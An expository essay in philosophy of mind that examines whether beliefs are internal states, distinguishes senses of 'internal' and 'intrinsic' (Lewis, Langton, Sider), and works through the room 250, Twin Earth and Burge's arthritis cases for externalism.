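# Belief as an Internal Mental State, and Whether It Requires an Intrinsic Property

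## What does it mean to call a belief internal?

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has in taking something to be the case. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in there. Her belief that there is beer in the fridge explains her walk only together with her desire for one. Believing in this sense requires no special conviction or reflection. Most beliefs are as mundane as the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), such as that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk.

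People ordinarily speak of beliefs as being inside the mind, and most philosophers of mind accept some version of this view. Some also make a stronger claim, that a belief must be, or contain, an *intrinsic* property of the believer. Roughly, this is a property the believer has whatever the surroundings, so an exact duplicate of the believer would have it too. The familiar view can easily seem to imply the stronger claim because "internal" and "belief" each have several meanings.

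### What "belief" refers to

Philosophers usually class belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. An attitude is a stance someone takes towards a proposition. Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge. Her flatmate may doubt, hope or fear that there is, which would be a different attitude towards the same proposition.

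People keep their beliefs while they think about other things. Eve, for example, believes that birds are cute. Her belief is *occurrent* when she watches a sparrow and thinks that birds are cute, and the rest of the time it is a *standing* belief (many authors say "dispositional"). She can have the standing belief while she is asleep, just as it can be true that Corina runs a six-minute mile while Corina is asleep. Nearly all of a person's beliefs at any moment are standing ones, so a sleeping person must be able to meet whatever requirements there are for believing something.

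There is a further distinction to draw within a single belief. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, and remembers it. Kai is now in a certain *state*, the state of believing this. The belief has a *content*, that garden snails are hermaphrodites, and the content settles what the world must be like for the belief to be true. And somewhere in Kai's brain, on the usual view, there is a *vehicle*: the physical or computational item that carries the content, perhaps a pattern of connections between neurons. (Representational theories of belief insist on a vehicle. Dispositional theories, which look to how a person is apt to act and react, do not.)

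In everyday speech "the belief" can mean any of these, and they are not inside Kai in the same way. A vehicle has a place in the head, but a content does not, since a million people can believe the same thing about snails without its being in a million places. The state belongs to Kai as a whole person, as being tired does. The claim that beliefs are internal therefore depends on which of these the speaker means. The label "externalism" is ambiguous too, since philosophers use it both for a view about contents and for a view about vehicles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, these views are logically independent, and even the word "external" has a different meaning in each.

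### Four senses of "internal"

In the plainest sense, a belief is internal because it is located inside the believer, as a kidney is. Debates about the mind often start from this spatial sense. Bartlett, in *Whither internalism?*, defines what he calls traditional internalism as the thesis that a subject's mental states at a time *supervene* on the subject's internal physical state at that time, meaning that the mental states cannot differ unless the physical state does. On this view, one need not look outside the body for what fixes a subject's mental states. Yet location by itself does not seem to be what anybody cares about. McGinn, in *Externalism Re-Formulated*, imagines a creature whose brain is in its chest and fixes everything the creature thinks. Its thoughts are not in its head, but no one would take that as support for externalism.

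In a second, causal sense, a state is internal if it lies between input and behaviour on the causal path from one to the other. This sense matters most to functionalists, who define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Marian David's *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) gives the stock example that to be in pain is to be in some internal state that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes groans and winces. Functionalists treat belief similarly. The sight of rain typically produces the belief that it is raining, which combines with a wish to stay dry and beliefs about umbrellas to cause the person to pick up an umbrella.

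The third sense concerns knowledge. You have to find out your own height or date of birth by the same kind of investigation as anyone else, but you normally need no evidence to say what you think or hope, and other people presume that you are right unless they have some reason to doubt it. *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) draws this contrast, and Donald Davidson, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), calls the phenomenon first person authority. He allows that people are fallible about their own minds and sometimes deceive themselves, though he thinks this could not be the standard case. Farkas (2003), in *What Is Externalism?*, finds the authority most plausible for occurrent thoughts and experiences, and holds that knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires needs a more complicated account.

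The stronger claim depends on the last sense of "internal", in which a property is internal if it is intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* illustrates the idea with a penny. The penny's shape is arguably intrinsic, but its being in someone's pocket is not. An exact copy of the penny would have the same shape wherever it was. Many people expect beliefs to be like the shape in this respect. In *Psychophysical Supervenience* (1982), Jaegwon Kim wrote that most of us are strongly inclined to think that a person's replica would share that person's beliefs, memories, hopes and dislikes.

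### Why the senses come apart

These four descriptions pick out different things, as fairly ordinary cases show. A man's height is intrinsic to him, or nearly so, but he has no special way of knowing it. His brain states are spatially inside him, but, as Farkas points out, he learns about them as he learns about the rest of the world, with the help of other people and their instruments. She adds the case of a meningitis patient in 1750, when nobody had identified the bacterium that causes the disease. The bacterium was inside his skull, but it was as hidden from him as the chemistry of a distant lake.

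The causal sense also differs from the spatial one. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an item such as a notebook can sometimes do cognitive work for its owner, and so form part of the owner's mind. Even if one rejects that conclusion, a person who looks up an address in a notebook and then walks there has used something that is on the path from question to behaviour but outside the skin. Philosophers also treat Descartes as the model of an internalist, although he held that the mind is an immaterial soul and that thoughts are not physical states of the body. They do so because he took a person's thoughts to be independent of the physical world around them and open to that person in a special way.

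Davidson's sunburn example matters most for what follows. Several philosophers had argued that what people believe depends partly on things outside them, and some had concluded that beliefs are therefore not in the head. Davidson accepted the premise but rejected the inference. One might as well argue, he wrote, that since being sunburned presupposes the sun, a sunburn is not a condition of the skin. A sunburn plainly is a condition of the skin, but someone else's skin could be in exactly the same condition from another cause, such as a sunlamp. The two patches of skin would match in every intrinsic respect, "yet one of us is really sunburned and the other not." So a sunburn is internal in the spatial sense, but being sunburned is not an intrinsic property. The course handout *What's in the head* (2025) reports a similar example from Robert Stalnaker's *On What's in the Head* (1989). Stalnaker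 allows that his belief that there is water in his taps is in his head, but only in the sense that a scorpion bite on his leg is on his leg.

Being caused by the sun is part of what a sunburn *is*. Many conditions have outside causes without depending on them in this way. The same afternoon on the beach might also start a skin cancer, but a tumour of exactly that make-up would still be cancer if an X-ray machine had caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* makes the same contrast between cancer and a mosquito bite. A surgeon could copy the mark perfectly, but the copy would not be a mosquito bite. Nearly every belief has outside causes. Sydney's belief about the fridge probably goes back to a trip to the shop, but we can't yet tell from this whether her believing it is like having a tumour or like having a sunburn.

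Davidson saw that comparing beliefs to sunburns invites an objection about self-knowledge. A scientist who may examine only the skin, and who knows nothing of its history, cannot tell whether it is sunburned. Similarly, a person who looks inward might detect some inner condition but be unable to say which belief it is. Davidson replied that the objection relies on a false picture of the mind as a theatre in which a self watches a show. Without that picture, he argued, a belief can depend on outside things and its owner can still know it with authority. Farkas disagrees. She argues that if two situations would seem exactly the same to a person, that person's authority cannot extend to a difference between them. She proposes to define the internal as what makes a difference to how things appear to the subject. Whether private states must be intrinsic is therefore in dispute, and the fact that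 we usually know what we think cannot settle it.

Gertler (2012) believes, in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, that shifts of this kind explain why philosophers who argue about whether thoughts are internal so often talk past one another. The theory of knowledge has a similar ambiguity. Gertler (2015) recounts in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism* that "internalism" about justified belief sometimes means that what justifies a belief lies within the thinker, and sometimes that the thinker has access to it.

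### Three readings of the requirement

Distinguishing these senses of "internal" lets us state the question precisely. Does believing something require the believer to have an intrinsic property? If so, is that property the belief itself, part of it, or only something that underlies it?

On the *identity reading*, believing is itself an intrinsic property. If Kai believes that garden snails are hermaphrodites, then any exact duplicate of Kai believes it too, whatever planet the duplicate is on and whatever its past. Believing would be like having a tumour of a certain make-up. Philosophers usually have this reading in mind when they speak of internalism, or individualism, about belief. Kim's remark about replicas expresses the intuition behind it.

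The *component reading* is a weaker claim. It says that believing has an intrinsic part and a relational part, and that duplicates must share the first but may differ in the second. Weight is similar. An astronaut weighs less on the Moon than on Earth because the gravitational field is weaker, but the astronaut's mass is the same, and mass is useful in physics by itself. Some philosophers hope to separate out the organism's contribution to belief in the same way and keep it as a purified belief, free of the environment. That part has to be recognisably psychological, not just a fact about the brain. It also has to be intrinsic, and Stalnaker doubts that such parts are easy to isolate. If we subtract the foot from a footprint, a foot-shaped dent remains. But a dent counts as foot-shaped only because of what feet are generally like, which is a fact about something other than the sand.

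The weakest version is the *basis reading*, which says that wherever there is a belief, some intrinsic condition of the believer underlies it. This condition need not be the belief itself, or a part that all such believers share. Hard drives are similar. They may be made of steel or plastic and use magnetic tape or lasers, and each works because of how it is built, though they share no single construction. Functionalists often think of mental states this way. They distinguish the property of being in *some* state that plays a given causal role from the particular state that plays it in a given creature, which may vary between creatures. Davidson's position also belongs here. He holds that each particular belief is a state of the body, and that it is the belief it is partly because of its causal relations to things outside.

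This last reading needs a restriction, because it can become trivial. Every uncle has some mass and shape, but that does not mean being an uncle has an interesting intrinsic basis. The underlying condition must help explain why this person has this belief. Even with that restriction, the requirement is modest, and people who say that beliefs are "obviously" in the head may mean no more than this.

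Gertler's work suggests that what is intrinsic to a thinker may not be intrinsic to the thinker's thoughts. Suppose a patient with meningitis has a thought about the illness. The bacterium is inside the patient, so an exact duplicate of the patient would have it too. But the bacterium is distinct from the thought, and its presence is plausibly not an intrinsic feature of the thought. The requirement as stated here concerns what is intrinsic to the believer.

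The readings also differ in what would count against them. A single pair of duplicates who believed different things would refute the identity reading. The component reading could still be true in that case, provided the duplicates shared something that deserved to be called psychological. Only a stranger case would refute the basis reading, namely a believer whose own condition did nothing to explain the belief.

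## What makes a property intrinsic?

All three readings of the requirement rely on the idea that exact duplicates share their intrinsic properties. But a duplicate of Kai cannot share *all* of Kai's properties, since only one of them can be sitting in Kai's chair, so the duplicate has to share just the intrinsic ones. This makes the definition circular, because intrinsic properties are those that duplicates share, and duplicates are things that share their intrinsic properties. The circularity does little harm in easy cases, such as the shape of a penny, but belief is not an easy case.

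### Lewis's three characterisations

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Extrinsic properties* (1999), a short paper that first appeared in 1983, introduced the notion in several ways, of which three have shaped the later discussion:

- *Aboutness.* A statement that ascribes an intrinsic property to a thing is entirely about that thing. "The penny is round" is about the penny alone, while "the penny is in Anna's pocket" is about something larger that includes the penny.
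- *In virtue of.* A thing has its intrinsic properties in virtue of the way that thing itself is, and nothing else.
- *Duplication.* Any perfect duplicate of a thing shares its intrinsic properties, whereas duplicates in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic properties.

Lewis gives shape, charge and internal structure as examples of intrinsic properties, and being a brother, being in debt and "thinking of Vienna" as examples of extrinsic ones. He doesn't argue for the last example, though anyone who expects a person's replica to share all that person's thoughts will want an argument for it.

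Lewis took the three characterisations to pick out a single notion, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), they plausibly pick out several. A perfect duplicate of Obama would not be Obama, so the property of being Obama fails the duplication test, even though Obama seems to have it in virtue of how he himself is. The property of being such that there is a number passes the test if numbers exist necessarily, because everything then has it and duplicates can never differ in it. But "Obama is such that there is a number" does not seem to be entirely about Obama.

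Sider (1996), in *Intrinsic Properties*, concludes that there are two notions. The qualitative notion concerns what a thing is like, and the non-qualitative notion also covers being that very thing. Debates about belief need the qualitative one. If being Kai were among Kai's intrinsic properties, nobody else could share them all, and no comparison between two people could ever count against internalism. Eddon (2011), in *Intrinsicality and Hyperintensionality*, finds this defence too easy, because the author of almost any failed definition could say that it captures some special notion of "intrinsic". She thinks that being a particular person is plainly intrinsic in the ordinary philosophical sense. She may be right about the word, but the dispute about belief is over what a believer is like, and the duplication test fits that dispute better. (John Searle uses "intrinsic" differently again,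 for meaning that does not depend on observers.)

The test must cover possible duplicates as well as actual ones. Suppose that no man has a mass of 500 kilograms. Then no two actual duplicates differ in whether they are popular 500-kilogram men, so a test limited to actual duplicates would count that property as intrinsic. But it isn't intrinsic, because there could be two such men, exactly alike, of whom only one was popular. Possible duplicates are also needed to apply the test to people, since no actual person has an exact duplicate.

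### The Langton and Lewis definition

None of the three characterisations would help someone who did not already grasp "intrinsic". Marshall makes this point about the phrase "in virtue of how it is" in *Analyses of Intrinsicality in terms of Naturalness*. If how a man is includes having a niece, then he is an uncle in virtue of how he is, and being an uncle would count as intrinsic. To rule this out, we have to say "in virtue of how he is *intrinsically*", which makes the characterisation circular.

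In 1982, Jaegwon Kim suggested, in effect, that an intrinsic property is one that a thing could have even if it were alone in the universe. Langton and Lewis (1999), in *Defining ‘intrinsic’*, call a thing *lonely* if it does not coexist with any contingent object wholly distinct from it, and *accompanied* otherwise. A contingent object is one that might not have existed, so a lonely thing can coexist with numbers. It can also have parts, since they are not wholly distinct from it. Kim's definition excludes being an uncle, but it counts loneliness as intrinsic because a lonely thing has that property, and loneliness is obviously not intrinsic.

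Langton and Lewis repair the definition in stages. They start from the idea that if a property is intrinsic, whether a thing has it should not depend on whether the thing is accompanied. They call a property *independent of accompaniment* if all four combinations are possible: a lonely thing having it, a lonely thing lacking it, an accompanied thing having it, and an accompanied thing lacking it. Loneliness now fails the test because no accompanied thing can have it.

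Some artificial properties still pass the test, such as being either cubical and lonely or non-cubical and accompanied. Lonely cubes and accompanied spheres have this property, while lonely spheres and accompanied cubes lack it. Both lonely and accompanied things can therefore have or lack it, but only because one half of the "or" covers the lonely cases and the other covers the accompanied ones.

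Langton and Lewis therefore set aside *disjunctive* properties. They call a property disjunctive if it can be expressed by joining other properties with "or", and those other properties are much more *natural* than it is. The second condition is needed because even being cubical can be expressed with an "or", as being either cubical and red or cubical and not red. They leave open exactly what makes a property natural. Perhaps natural properties are those that make things genuinely alike, or those that play a special role in our thinking.

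A property is *basic intrinsic* if it is independent of accompaniment and is neither disjunctive nor the negation of a disjunctive property. Two things are *duplicates* if they have exactly the same basic intrinsic properties. A property is *intrinsic* if two possible duplicates can never differ in whether they have it. Some disjunctive properties are therefore intrinsic even though they are not basic intrinsic. Being a cube or a sphere is one example, because duplicates never differ in whether they have it.

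Here is how three properties fare on independence:

| Property | Lonely thing has it? | Lonely thing lacks it? | Accompanied thing has it? | Accompanied thing lacks it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a mass of 500 kg | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Being an uncle | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Being the only round thing | Possible (a lonely ball) | Possible (a lonely cube) | Possible (a ball among cubes) | Possible (a ball among balls) |

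Having a mass of 500 kg is independent of accompaniment. Mass is a fundamental property in physics, so having a particular mass is presumably not disjunctive. Having a mass of 500 kg is therefore a basic intrinsic property, and so intrinsic.

Being an uncle is not independent, so it is not a basic intrinsic property. This alone does not make it extrinsic, since some intrinsic properties are not basic. It is extrinsic because an uncle could have a duplicate who was an only child. The two men would share every basic intrinsic property, but only one would be an uncle.

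Being the only round thing is a harder case, because it is independent of accompaniment and yet extrinsic. Langton and Lewis exclude it from the basic intrinsic properties because they regard its negation as disjunctive. A thing fails to be the only round thing if it is either not round, or round and accompanied by another round thing. The duplication test then correctly classes the property as extrinsic, since a ball among cubes could have a duplicate in a box of balls.

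### Objections to the definition

Much of the criticism concerns naturalness. In *Intrinsic Properties and Combinatorial Principles*, Weatherson (2001) reports an objection by Stephen Yablo to the treatment of the property of being the only round thing. One can also describe the negation of this property as being accompanied by a round thing *if* round. This differs from being round *and* accompanied by a round thing only in having "if" instead of "and", and it is hard to see why that should make it much less natural. Yablo also doubts that judgements about naturalness are relevant to whether a property is intrinsic.

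Dan Marshall and Josh Parsons proposed a counterexample, the property of being such that there is a cube. This property is independent of accompaniment and clearly extrinsic, so the definition works only if the property is disjunctive. One can express it as being a cube or being accompanied by a cube, but being accompanied by a cube looks no more natural than the original property. In *Marshall and Parsons on ‘Intrinsic’*, Langton and Lewis (2001) reply that joining unrelated properties with "or" always makes the result less natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not obvious why that is so, or what "unrelated" means when both properties involve cubes.

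Weatherson tries to save the general strategy by adding conditions. He argues that an intrinsic property should be independent of how many other things have any given intrinsic property and of what lies around the thing, as well as of whether the thing has company. This deals with the cube, but it does not seem to deal with Marshall's example, the property of having a part that is one metre away from something. A table can have this property because two of its own parts are a metre apart, or because a chair is a metre from one of its legs. Lewis found several of the alleged counterexamples unconvincing, but he still revised the definition in *Redefining 'Intrinsic'* (2001).

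There is an argument that intrinsicality cannot be defined without appealing to naturalness. Being an electron is intrinsic, but being either an accompanied electron or a lonely positron is not. Yet Marshall argues that, on plausible assumptions, the two properties have the same pattern of instances across possible worlds, so a definition that uses only logic, possibility and the relation of part to whole cannot distinguish them.

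These difficulties are less serious for the belief debate than they look. The critics and the defenders agree about which of these properties are intrinsic, and they use that agreement to test the definitions. Lewis's simpler account from 1986 is also available as a fallback. On that account, two things are duplicates if their parts, down to the smallest, can be paired so that the paired parts have the same fundamental properties and stand in the same fundamental relations. If physics supplies the fundamental properties, a duplicate of Kai matches Kai particle for particle.

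### Relations and parts

A property can be both relational and intrinsic, although people often use the two words as opposites. Most people have longer legs than arms. This property depends on how some things are related to others, but those things are all parts of the person, so a duplicate would have it too. The example is not quite conclusive, because whether something counts as a leg might depend on facts outside the body. Having a part smaller than oneself is a clearer example, because it is relational but no change in the surroundings could take it away.

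A thing can also have some extrinsic properties without being related to anything outside it. A stone alone in the universe would have the property of not being within a mile of a rhododendron. This property is extrinsic because a duplicate of the stone could lack it by lying next to a rhododendron.

The fact that belief involves relations does not show that it is extrinsic. A belief may owe its character to its connections with the believer's other beliefs, desires and perceptual states, and a duplicate of the believer would share those connections. Whether belief also involves relations to things outside the believer is a separate question.

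A related mistake is to infer that if a part's property is extrinsic, the corresponding property of the whole must be extrinsic too. Driving the minute hand of a clock is not intrinsic to the gear that drives it, since an exact copy of the gear could be lying in a drawer. But the clock's property of containing a gear connected to its minute hand in that way is intrinsic, since any duplicate of the clock would also contain one. Lewis allows for this when he says that a thing may have an extrinsic property in virtue of the way "some larger whole" is.

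The vehicle of a belief may be like the gear. Suppose a pattern of connections in Kai's brain stores information about snails only because of how the rest of the brain uses it. A copy of that patch of tissue in a dish would store nothing about snails. This would not show that Kai's having the belief depends on anything outside Kai, because every duplicate of Kai has the rest of the brain too. An argument against internalism about believers has to show that having a belief depends on something outside the believer, not just on something outside the vehicle.

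### Houses, rocks and thinkers

Many everyday properties are extrinsic because whether an object has them depends partly on what is attached to it. In *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties*, Sider (2001) gives the example of House-minus, which is all of his house except for one window. House-minus is not a house. If it were, he would own thousands of houses, one for each small piece that could be left out. But if the window had never existed, House-minus would have been a house, so being a house is not intrinsic.

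Sider calls a property *maximal* if, roughly, large parts of a thing that has it do not have it themselves. He thinks such properties are very common, and his examples include being a table, a rock, a cat or a person. Weatherson argues that if large parts of rocks were rocks, anyone who tossed a rock in the air and caught it would be juggling seventeen rocks. The property of being a rock is also a problem for the Langton and Lewis definition. A rock could exist all alone, being a rock is independent of accompaniment, and by the standards of ordinary thought being a rock is about as natural as a property can be. The definition would then count being a rock as intrinsic, although it is not.

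The closest discussion of whether being a thinker is intrinsic concerns consciousness. Trenton Merricks imagined Mary, who has lost a finger, and Martha, who is just like Mary but still has that finger. All of Martha except that finger ("Martha-minus") is an atom-for-atom duplicate of Mary. Mary is conscious, but Merricks argued that Martha-minus is not, because there is only one conscious being where Martha is. Since he took consciousness to be intrinsic, he concluded that the intrinsic properties and arrangement of a thing's atoms do not determine all its intrinsic properties.

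Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, concludes instead that consciousness is maximal and therefore extrinsic. Martha-minus has a complete working brain, and she fails to be conscious only because she is part of something slightly larger that also meets consciousness's intrinsic requirements. Sider uses "conscious*" for what Mary and Martha-minus share, which is all that consciousness requires of a thing intrinsically. In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks stands by his argument and insists that there is exactly one conscious entity in such cases.

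The same reasoning applies to belief, though Sider does not extend it that far. Let Kai-minus be all of Kai except one finger. If being a thinker is maximal, Kai-minus is not a thinker and believes nothing about snails. But a person who had lost that finger could be an exact duplicate of Kai-minus and believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites. The two duplicates would then differ in belief, so the identity reading of the requirement would be false.

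This seems too easy a way to refute internalism. Kai-minus is disqualified by a convention about how we count thinkers, and no internalist meant to deny that we have such conventions. An internalist could reply that Kai-minus does have the belief and that only the noun "believer" is maximal, or could restrict internalism to whole thinkers, excluding their large parts. Either way, the example is a reason not to rely on the feeling that being a thinker is obviously intrinsic, since people have the same feeling about being a rock. Even without the maximality condition, being a thinker might not be intrinsic, because there may be other outside requirements, such as the right sort of causal history.

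### Internalism as a claim about duplicates

With these points in place, we can state internalism about belief, the identity reading of the requirement, more exactly:

*For any possible x and y, if x and y are duplicates, then x and y have the same beliefs.*

This is a *supervenience* thesis, meaning that two people cannot differ in their beliefs unless they also differ intrinsically. The converse does not hold, since Kai and Corina can both believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites even though their brains differ in many ways.

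Internalism requires that any two possible duplicates agree in their beliefs, which is much stronger than requiring this only of people who actually exist. Sider imagines that his father is so dignified that he inspires respect in his son. Even if a law of psychology guaranteed that such dignity produced respect, being respected by his son would not be intrinsic to the father, because there could be a man exactly like him whose son did not respect him. Similarly, a law that made all actual duplicates agree in their beliefs would not be enough for internalism.

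The thesis also compares x and y as they are at a particular time. On Peter Vallentyne's definition, a property is intrinsic if a thing would still have it after we removed everything else from the world, including all other times. Kai's schooldays, like the house next door, are therefore not part of how Kai is now. Internalism implies that a duplicate of Kai who came into existence a minute ago would believe everything Kai believes.

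The mere possibility of two duplicates with different beliefs would refute the thesis, provided the difference does not come from how we count thinkers. The duplicates may have different surroundings or pasts but, as with the tumours, a difference in causes alone is not enough. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet that differs from ours in the chemistry of what its people call "water", is the best-known source of such pairs. An internalist can resist such an example by denying either that the two people are duplicates or that their beliefs differ.

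## Do exact duplicates share all their beliefs?

Philosophers have described several pairs of duplicates who seem to believe different things. If even one pair really does, internalism is false. In the simplest case, the duplicates are in different rooms.

### Room 250

Suppose Kai is sitting in room 250 of an office building. An exact duplicate of Kai is sitting in an identical office one floor up, where a prankster has changed the sign on the door to "250". Each of them remembers reading the sign, and each thinks, "I am in room 250." Only Kai is right. The argument against internalism then runs:

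1. Kai and the duplicate are exactly alike intrinsically.
2. Kai's belief is true, and the duplicate's is false.
3. If two people believe the same thing, their beliefs are both true or both false.
4. So people who are exactly alike intrinsically can believe different things.

Yli-Vakkuri (2017), in *Semantic externalism without thought experiments*, contends that reasoning of this kind settles the debate. He needs only two principles. The first is that matching beliefs of duplicates can differ in truth, and the second is that a belief is true exactly when its content is true. It follows, in a very weak logic, that duplicates can differ in the contents of their beliefs. He thinks it absurd to reject the second principle, because someone could then believe that snow is white and be wrong even though snow is white.

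Sawyer (2018) is an externalist who would welcome such a proof, but in *Is there a deductive argument for semantic externalism?* she does not accept this one. Words like "I", "here" and "that" are *indexical*, which means that what they pick out depends on who uses them and where. Sawyer finds in the work of Tyler Burge and Gabriel Segal an account on which indexical beliefs have incomplete contents. On this account, Kai and the duplicate share a content that is like a sentence with a gap, "… is in room 250", which is neither true nor false until someone applies it to a particular person. Each of them applies it to themselves, and only one of them is right, so premise 3 is false for beliefs of this kind. Yli-Vakkuri's absurd result does not follow either, because it arises only for complete contents, such as that snow is white.

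Burge is the best-known defender of externalism, and he also thinks that such cases show little. In *Other Bodies*, Burge (1982) imagines that Alfred believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If we had given him an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside, his belief would have been false instead of true. But Burge sees no difference in Alfred's state of mind, only in which apple he is related to.

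This reply commits the internalist to saying that the same content can be true for Kai and false for someone else, a consequence that, as Yli-Vakkuri notes, David Lewis had already pointed out. It conflicts with our usual assumption that what a person believes, together with the facts, determines whether the person is right. That seems acceptable for thoughts about oneself. A stronger case against internalism would need a belief that contains no "I", "here" or "that".

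### Twin Earth

The most famous attempt at a counterexample comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. On Twin Earth, the liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes is not H2O but a compound whose long formula Putnam shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before anyone on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth.

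Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" applies only to H2O, even though Oscar has never heard of hydrogen. When people point to a glass and say "this is water", they mean the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that they and their neighbours call water. It may take a great deal of scientific investigation to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. Someone on Earth in 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, though nobody could have detected the mistake for another fifty years or so. Twin Oscar's word applies only to XYZ, for the same reason. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", since the two men's words differ in meaning although nothing inside the men differs.

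This conclusion was about words. Putnam thought the two men were in the same psychological state, and called it absurd to think otherwise. He was using "psychological state" in a restricted sense, for states a person could be in even if nobody and nothing else existed. Many ordinary states do not qualify, such as jealousy of a rival, which requires the rival to exist.

Colin McGinn and Burge extended the argument to belief. People normally use sentences to express what they believe. If both men sincerely say "water quenches thirst", and the sentence means something different on each planet, they presumably believe different things:

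1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are exactly alike intrinsically.
2. Oscar believes that water quenches thirst.
3. Twin Oscar does not believe that water quenches thirst, since he has never come across water or heard of it.
4. So people who are exactly alike intrinsically can believe different things.

As it stands, premise 1 is false. The human body is about 60% water, so Twin Oscar's body would have to be full of XYZ, and he would not be a duplicate of Oscar. This is easily fixed by choosing a substance that people do not contain in any quantity. Putnam offers a version in which Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and only a metallurgist could tell the difference. Burge also mentions elms and mackerel. Most writers have stayed with water because it is familiar.

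A more serious problem would arise if Twin Earth were just another version of the room 250 case. Putnam encouraged this reading by saying that "water" has a hidden indexical element and means something like "the liquid around here". If he was right, the two men could share a single incomplete thought and apply it to different liquids. Burge argues that he was wrong, because "here" picks out a new place whenever the speaker moves, but "water" does not change in this way. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth, he would be right to say "I am here" but wrong to point at a lake and say "that's water".

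Burge adds that when we report that Oscar believes water quenches thirst, the word "water" conveys how Oscar thinks of the liquid as well as which liquid it is. We cannot safely replace it with "the liquid that covers two-thirds of the Earth", because Oscar might not know this about water. Burge concludes that the two men differ in their thoughts, and not only in what their thoughts apply to, which makes Twin Earth a better argument than the room 250 example.

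Internalists can still reject premise 3. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might count as a kind of water, depending on the details of the story. Segal holds that both men have the same concept, which applies to H2O, XYZ and anything else they could not tell apart from those two. Burge replies that anyone who says this about water must say it about aluminium and helium too, which he finds completely implausible. Sawyer gives an example that raises another problem for Segal's view. Suppose Oscar has somehow learned about oxygen and guesses that water always contains it. We would naturally say that he has guessed correctly, but on Segal's view he is mistaken, because his concept also covers XYZ, which contains no oxygen.

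Segal's own argument starts from concepts of kinds that do not exist. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they thought burning things gave off. There is no phlogiston, so it cannot have contributed to what those chemists believed. Yet they had beliefs about it, which they used to reason and design experiments, and they would have reasoned the same way if phlogiston had been real. Segal infers that a concept of a natural kind can have a content to which the environment adds nothing, and he suspects that this is true of "water" as well. Paul Boghossian makes a similar argument using Dry Earth, an imagined planet where our duplicates have the illusion that a clear liquid runs from their taps. Externalists have to say what these people believe when they say "water is wet", and Boghossian thinks none of the available answers is plausible.

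Externalists allow that people can think about a substance they have never met, for example by hearing others theorise about it. That doesn't help with Dry Earth, where the liquid doesn't exist. But the phlogiston argument proves less than Segal wants. A child's letter to Father Christmas has content although Father Christmas doesn't exist. It doesn't follow that when the child writes to a real aunt, the aunt plays no part in determining whom the letter is to. Likewise, some beliefs about kinds may depend on the world for their content while others do not. Segal's stronger argument is that the chemists would have reasoned and acted the same way whether or not phlogiston existed. This raises the separate question of whether a belief must be intrinsic to explain behaviour.

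### Arthritis and deference to experts

Twin Earth depends on a difference in the physical world. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that a difference in how other people use a word is enough for exact duplicates to have different beliefs.

He describes a patient who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. The patient correctly thinks that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

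Burge then imagines a situation in which the same patient has exactly the same bodily history from birth until he speaks to the doctor. He has the same pains, and he hears and says the same words, but doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. Philosophers often call this wider condition "tharthritis". When the patient says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he may be saying something true. According to Burge, he has no beliefs about arthritis, since it is hard to see where he could have picked up the idea.

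1. The patient is intrinsically the same in both situations.
2. In the actual situation, he believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
3. In the alternative situation, he does not believe this.
4. So what a person believes can vary while everything intrinsic to the person stays the same.

If the argument succeeds, externalism applies to far more than chemistry and biology. Burge gives similar examples about sofas and contracts, and says he could equally have used a colour word or an action verb. The examples work because people defer to those who know better. Putnam had already noticed this about language. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, because other speakers could tell them apart. Burge holds that people defer about things as well as about words. The patient relies on his doctor to tell him what arthritis is, so the doctor's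 community helps determine what he was thinking about.

Internalists usually reject premise 2. Kent Bach, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, argued that the patient's misunderstanding will lead him to make odd inferences about the disease, and that these are evidence that he has "some notion other than arthritis". Segal finds it peculiar to credit the patient with our concept when he doesn't know that arthritis simply is an inflammation of the joints. Tim Crane argues that the patient is disposed to behave in the same ways in both situations, so there is no reason to think that his concepts differ. On Crane's and Segal's accounts, the patient believes in both situations that he has tharthritis in his thigh, which is a perfectly good belief, though he uses the wrong word for it in our community.

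The patient's response to his doctor is evidence against this. If he had only been thinking about tharthritis, the doctor's remark would give him no reason to change his mind about his thigh. He could reply that he had been using the word in a wider sense. Instead he takes himself to have been wrong about his illness, as most of us would. Crane also assumes that people with the same dispositions must have the same concepts. This is very close to the point in dispute, since Burge stipulated that the dispositions match and claimed that the concepts still differ.

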